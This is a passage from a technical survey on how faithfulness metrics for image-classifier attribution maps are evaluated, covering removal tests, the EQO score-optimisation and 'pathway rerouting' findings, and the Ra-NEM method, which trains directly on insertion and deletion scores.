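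Single deletions also fail when either of two patches is enough for the prediction. Deleting one changes nothing, so the test gives both an effect of zero. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, when a penalty applies if either of two factors is unfavourable. The single-deletion score is still a removal test, though a better-controlled one, so agreement with it can't independently prove that removal tests are valid.

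There is little evidence that removal scores pick the methods that recover a known answer, and that evidence is mixed. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, ROAR correctly identified the worst possible ranking. But on two of Park and colleagues' three tabular datasets, it tended to give worse scores to attributions that matched the known features better. ROAR also ranked pure noise above most of the Grad-CAM maps in the *F-Fidelity* experiments on CIFAR-100.

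Tomsett and colleagues also tried to create attribution maps known to be correct, using images generated by simple rules. They succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not predict what happened with more complex ones. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, there is still little evidence from known correct maps that a good removal score indicates a correct map.

### High scores through a different route

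A method can also reach the top of a benchmark by optimising its score. Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) to find out what the insertion score rewards when nothing else constrains the map. For each image, EQO searches for masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, each containing the one before. If $q$ is the share of the image to be replaced, $\alpha$ a mask with values between 0 and 1, $R$ a random plain colour and $n$ the number of pixels, the search minimises

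$$-f\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - (1-q)\,n\Big|$$

The first term raises the class score $f$, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the mask at the required area. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

To test whether the altered images triggered the same internal computation as the photograph, Zhang and McMillan used the following procedure:

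1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. In the last block of layers before the classification head, find the channel whose removal lowers this probability most, and set it to zero.
3. Repeat until the probability has fallen by half.
4. Compute the insertion score again with all these channels switched off.
5. Divide the result by the ordinary insertion score to get $\rho$.

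If $\rho$ is 0.4, the map keeps 40% of its insertion score without the channels that supported the original prediction. A value near 1 means those channels hardly mattered to the score. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, because the model assigns the altered images to the right class through other internal features.

They also made a constrained version of EQO with a filter called ClipGrad. During the search, it blocks any step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version only prevents inactive units from becoming more active. The ImageNet results were:

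| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 $\rho$ | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

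Unconstrained EQO had by far the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores. With the supporting channels switched off, it kept about 80% of its insertion score, roughly twice the share for the other methods. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels had almost no effect.

On insertion, EQO beat the best existing method by 0.242 on VGG16 and 0.283 on ResNet50. With ClipGrad, only about a tenth of that lead remained. Some of the drop may be due to a more restricted search, but the fall in $\rho$ suggests that much of the lead depended on rerouting.

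When Zhang and McMillan ran the EQO search on all-black images, the networks predicted the requested class for at least 92.8% of the classes tested. The images contained no evidence for any class, so the masks themselves must have formed patterns that the networks recognised. With ClipGrad, the figure was 0.1% or less.

A high $\rho$ in the internal measurements may not indicate rerouting. The procedure stops switching off channels when the probability has halved, so other channels that supported the original prediction may remain, and a map that relied on those would also get a high $\rho$. EQO was still separated from the other methods at other stopping points and layers on VGG16, which makes this explanation less likely.

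Comparing activations directly is less conclusive. The paper states that EQO's activations were less similar to the originals than those of the comparison methods, by both mean squared error and cosine similarity. But in its table, Integrated Gradients had lower cosine similarity than EQO on both networks (0.260 against 0.344 on VGG16). A version of $\rho$ for a vision transformer, which masks image patches instead of channels, also did not separate EQO from two established methods.

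Every insertion step changes the internal activations somewhat, so Zhang and McMillan give no threshold beyond which a map is unfaithful. They show the problem only for insertion with constant and blurred fills, and suggest that the fill used in ROAD might reduce it.

### The case for training on the score

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise insertion and deletion to produce better maps. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to predict an attribution map from the classifier's internal representations and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each training image, it keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, with $k$ chosen at random, and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the original class.

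Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. They think Ra-NEM sometimes does worse because it predicts each map in one pass instead of searching separately for each image. EQO exploits the quirks of individual images, and predicting in one pass may also make that harder for Ra-NEM.

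Møller and colleagues defend their training target by arguing that insertion and deletion curves are already widely accepted as measures of faithfulness, so it makes sense to optimise them directly. Many methods already look for a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction, and the curves extend this aim to sets of every size. To answer the objection that the scores depend on the details of the test, they trained with three fills and random values of $k$, and evaluated with both curves.

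The results support this defence only in part. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three fills, but its lead over RISE fell from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. Training had also used all three fills, so the comparison doesn't show how Ra-NEM would do with an unfamiliar one. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM changed the prediction by removing 16.8% of the image, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this test also removes pixels and fills them with black.

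Other checks tested the target less directly. Ra-NEM's maps changed little when the researchers added noise to the input and a lot when they randomised the classifier's weights. Stability under noise doesn't show that a map is correct, and Møller and colleagues call the second result unsurprising because Ra-NEM's only input is the classifier's internal representations. None of these checks tests for pathway rerouting.

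A single ranking of pixels also cannot always identify the best set at every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best insertion curve does so if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition fails if, for example, pixel C alone gives a probability of 0.5, pixels A and B give 0.9 together but 0 separately, and adding only one of them to C changes nothing. The best single pixel is then C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking is right at both sizes. The order C, A, B gives 0.5 at each of the first two steps, while A, B, C gives 0 and then 0.9. The first order therefore has the larger area under the insertion curve, although it misses the best pair. Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models but point out that any single heatmap assumes some ranking.

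A method trained on the score has a leaderboard advantage that is weak evidence of faithfulness, so leaderboards should mark its results separately and include a test that its training did not use. The deletion score exposed EQO because EQO had optimised only insertion. It would be a weaker check on Ra-NEM or Schinagl and colleagues' AHA, which train on both kinds of removal. Zhang and McMillan suggest reporting insertion scores with $\rho$ or the all-black test. Developers could eventually optimise for those checks too, and ClipGrad already restricts the search in a way that favours a low $\rho$.
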